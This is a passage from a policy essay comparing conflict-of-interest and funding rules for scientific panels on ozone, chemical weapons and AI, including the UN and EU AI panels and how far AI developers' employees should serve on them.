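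For AI, the main evidence on this kind of influence comes from interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the United States. They asked what would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mostly about capture leading to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others.

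Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, making it the most common answer. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named influence over academics, and nine named the management of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the status industry figures have among policymakers.

These numbers show what the experts brought up, not how often companies get the outcomes they want. Seventeen people is a small sample, and the study concerns American policy in general rather than scientific panels. The study is still a good reason to ask how AI panels choose their topics, because a form listing a member's shares and past jobs won't show who set the agenda.

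Tucker and colleagues found no clear account of how the UN panel selected and ranked its topics. They ask why its preliminary report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they don't doubt those members' integrity. It is unclear whether developers benefit from the emphasis, since talk of catastrophe can make their products sound impressive but also strengthens the case for restricting them.

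A panel is harder to steer in this way if its members can raise questions themselves. EU panel members can do so through alerts. If three of them ask, the chair may also request a hearing at which outsiders give evidence. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Victims, customers and smaller companies could use such hearings to raise problems that developers would rather not discuss. However, the AI Office helps run the secretariat that would organise the hearings.

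### Who pays

TEAP's members are volunteers, so someone else has to pay for their time. For members from industry, the employer often pays and may hope for something in return, even if only early news about substitutes. Members must disclose who funds their participation.

Money can also bias a panel against an industry. Under rules published by the Ozone Secretariat, members must disclose paid consultancy for the agencies that help developing countries adopt alternatives. These consultants have a financial interest in further phase-outs, as methyl bromide producers do in further exemptions.

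A well-known dispute over undisclosed funding in AI concerned FrontierMath, a test made up of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's financial support only in December, when OpenAI announced a strong score. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. Nobody showed that OpenAI had misused its access, but outsiders had less reason to trust the score once they knew about that access. Scientific panels rely on such test results, so money can influence their findings even if no member is paid.

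The UN General Assembly encourages governments, foundations and the private sector to contribute voluntarily to the UN panel, and wants those contributions made public. A developer could therefore help fund it. None of the supporters named so far is a developer, but Tucker and colleagues object that the preliminary report gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate money from help in kind. They recommend pooling donations so that no donor's money pays for particular work.

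Pooling donations would stop a donor from sponsoring, say, a favourable brief on AI in medicine. It wouldn't help much if one donor provided most of the pool, because the panel would still worry about losing that donor. The EU's panel has less of this problem because the Commission pays members' fees and expenses from public money.

### How the conflict rules compare

| | TEAP | SAB | UN panel | EU panel |
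|---|---|---|---|---|
| May company employees serve? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no more than two members per affiliation | Employees of AI providers may not |
| What must members disclose? | Current interests, every year, and any major change within 30 days | Any activity that could affect their impartiality, immediately | Financial, professional and personal interests, at nomination and afterwards | Current interests and those of the past five years, including relevant family circumstances |
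| Who sees the disclosures? | The public | The Director-General and the other members | The resolution doesn't require publication | The public |
| What happens if there is a conflict? | The member withdraws from all or part of the work on that topic | The Director-General may ask the member to give up the activity or stop working for the board | The resolution sets out no procedure | The secretariat manages it, and the AI Office may dismiss a member who breaks the rules |

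TEAP's rules are the most detailed, partly because the parties have had time to revise them. UNEP's *Decision XVIII/19* updated the disclosure rules, and the 2012 decision replaced them with a full procedure. A member with a conflict can, for example, take part in discussions but not decisions, or stay out of both. Under the rules, a strong opinion isn't a conflict of interest, so opponents can't use one to remove either a critic or a supporter of an industry.

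If a TEAP member disputes a conflict and talks fail, the others can exclude that member from a topic only by a three-quarters majority. With 21 members, that means 15 of the remaining 20. Dismissing the member from the panel takes a two-thirds majority, or 14 of 21. Excluding a member from one topic therefore takes one more vote than dismissing the member, which was probably not intended. Excluding an ordinary committee member is easier, because the committee's co-chairs can do it themselves, subject to an appeal.

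TEAP also lets members withhold confidential commercial information from their declarations, but they must say that they have done so and stay out of all related discussions and decisions. An AI panel could sensibly use the same rule for people bound by confidentiality agreements with developers.

Under the OPCW's rules, less is made public and more depends on personal judgement. SAB members must report other members' possible conflicts as well as their own, and the Director-General decides what to do. This privacy may suit people who work in military laboratories, but outsiders cannot check whether the Director-General treats employees of chemical companies and defence ministries alike.

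The UN panel has members from industry, and little information about its members' interests is public. In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations from individual members. They compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and with the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews them in confidence. Given the UN panel's subject and membership, publishing the declarations seems better than reviewing them in confidence, and the panel also seems to need a rule on when members should step aside.

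The EU's rules are the strictest on employment, and its form also covers past interests, which TEAP's guidelines do not. Past interests matter in AI because people often move between companies, universities and research groups. Two members of the EU's panel, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Someone who has left a company may still own shares in it, have friends there or hold a grudge, and readers can allow for this only if they know about the former job.

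The EU's ban lasts only as long as a member's term, so a member could join a developer soon afterwards. TEAP's guidelines cover a little of this problem by treating a pending job application as a current interest, but they don't cover a mere hope of being hired. A waiting period would deal with that, but it would also deter good candidates, especially since the EU's panel is part-time and pays only for some tasks.

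### Whether AI developers would check one another

Parson's argument for industry members depends on rivalry, and AI developers are rivals. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Each had the skill and a commercial reason to look hard for weaknesses. A panel with engineers from both companies could probably get a frank answer about whether a safeguard worked, because one of them would know if the other was exaggerating.

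On some questions, though, the rivals want the same outcome. If a panel is considering tighter limits on all the most capable models, engineers from five different developers may all have the same interest in its decision. The large CFC producers could make money from a ban because they had substitutes to sell. AI developers have no obvious substitute for a more capable model, so they would see a limit on capability more as strawberry growers saw the end of methyl bromide.

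A developer with unusually good safeguards might welcome a rule requiring them, since its competitors would have to catch up. That would resemble the CFC case more closely. A large company may also favour expensive requirements because smaller competitors can't afford them. A panel should therefore be as careful with a developer's support for a rule as with its opposition.

The ozone committees benefited from including people who used the chemicals as well as people who made them. An AI panel could similarly include hospitals and banks that buy AI systems, security firms that respond to attacks, and insurers that pay for the damage. These organisations know less than developers about how models work, but they know how models fail in use, and they don't lose money if a developer has to delay a release. Some would have other reasons to resist a rule, particularly if they had built their business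 around a model it restricted.

Excluding developers altogether could leave a panel without the knowledge it needs. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, written before the EU had chosen its experts, points out that many of the best experts have received research grants from companies or tested models under contract. It argues that such ties need not be a problem if enough other members have none. The chemical weapons treaty shows how badly a panel can do without inside knowledge, although in that case governments kept the secrets.

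Other treaties allow exceptions to their conflict-of-interest rules. Under the UN's biodiversity treaty, the CBD, an expert group may include someone with a potential conflict if it couldn't otherwise cover the subject and certain conditions are met. An AI panel could use such an exception for a narrow topic that hardly anyone outside the companies has worked on, such as how developers secure the files that contain their models.

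Developers' employees can also help without being members. TEAP's rules allow a member who has withdrawn from a topic to answer colleagues' questions about it. An AI panel could similarly have a developer's engineers explain a test and then leave before the members discuss what it means. But the engineers would answer only what the panel thought to ask. Members who had recently worked for a developer would know better questions to ask, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly, so the EU's panel will probably need some new members with this experience each time its two-year terms come up for renewal.
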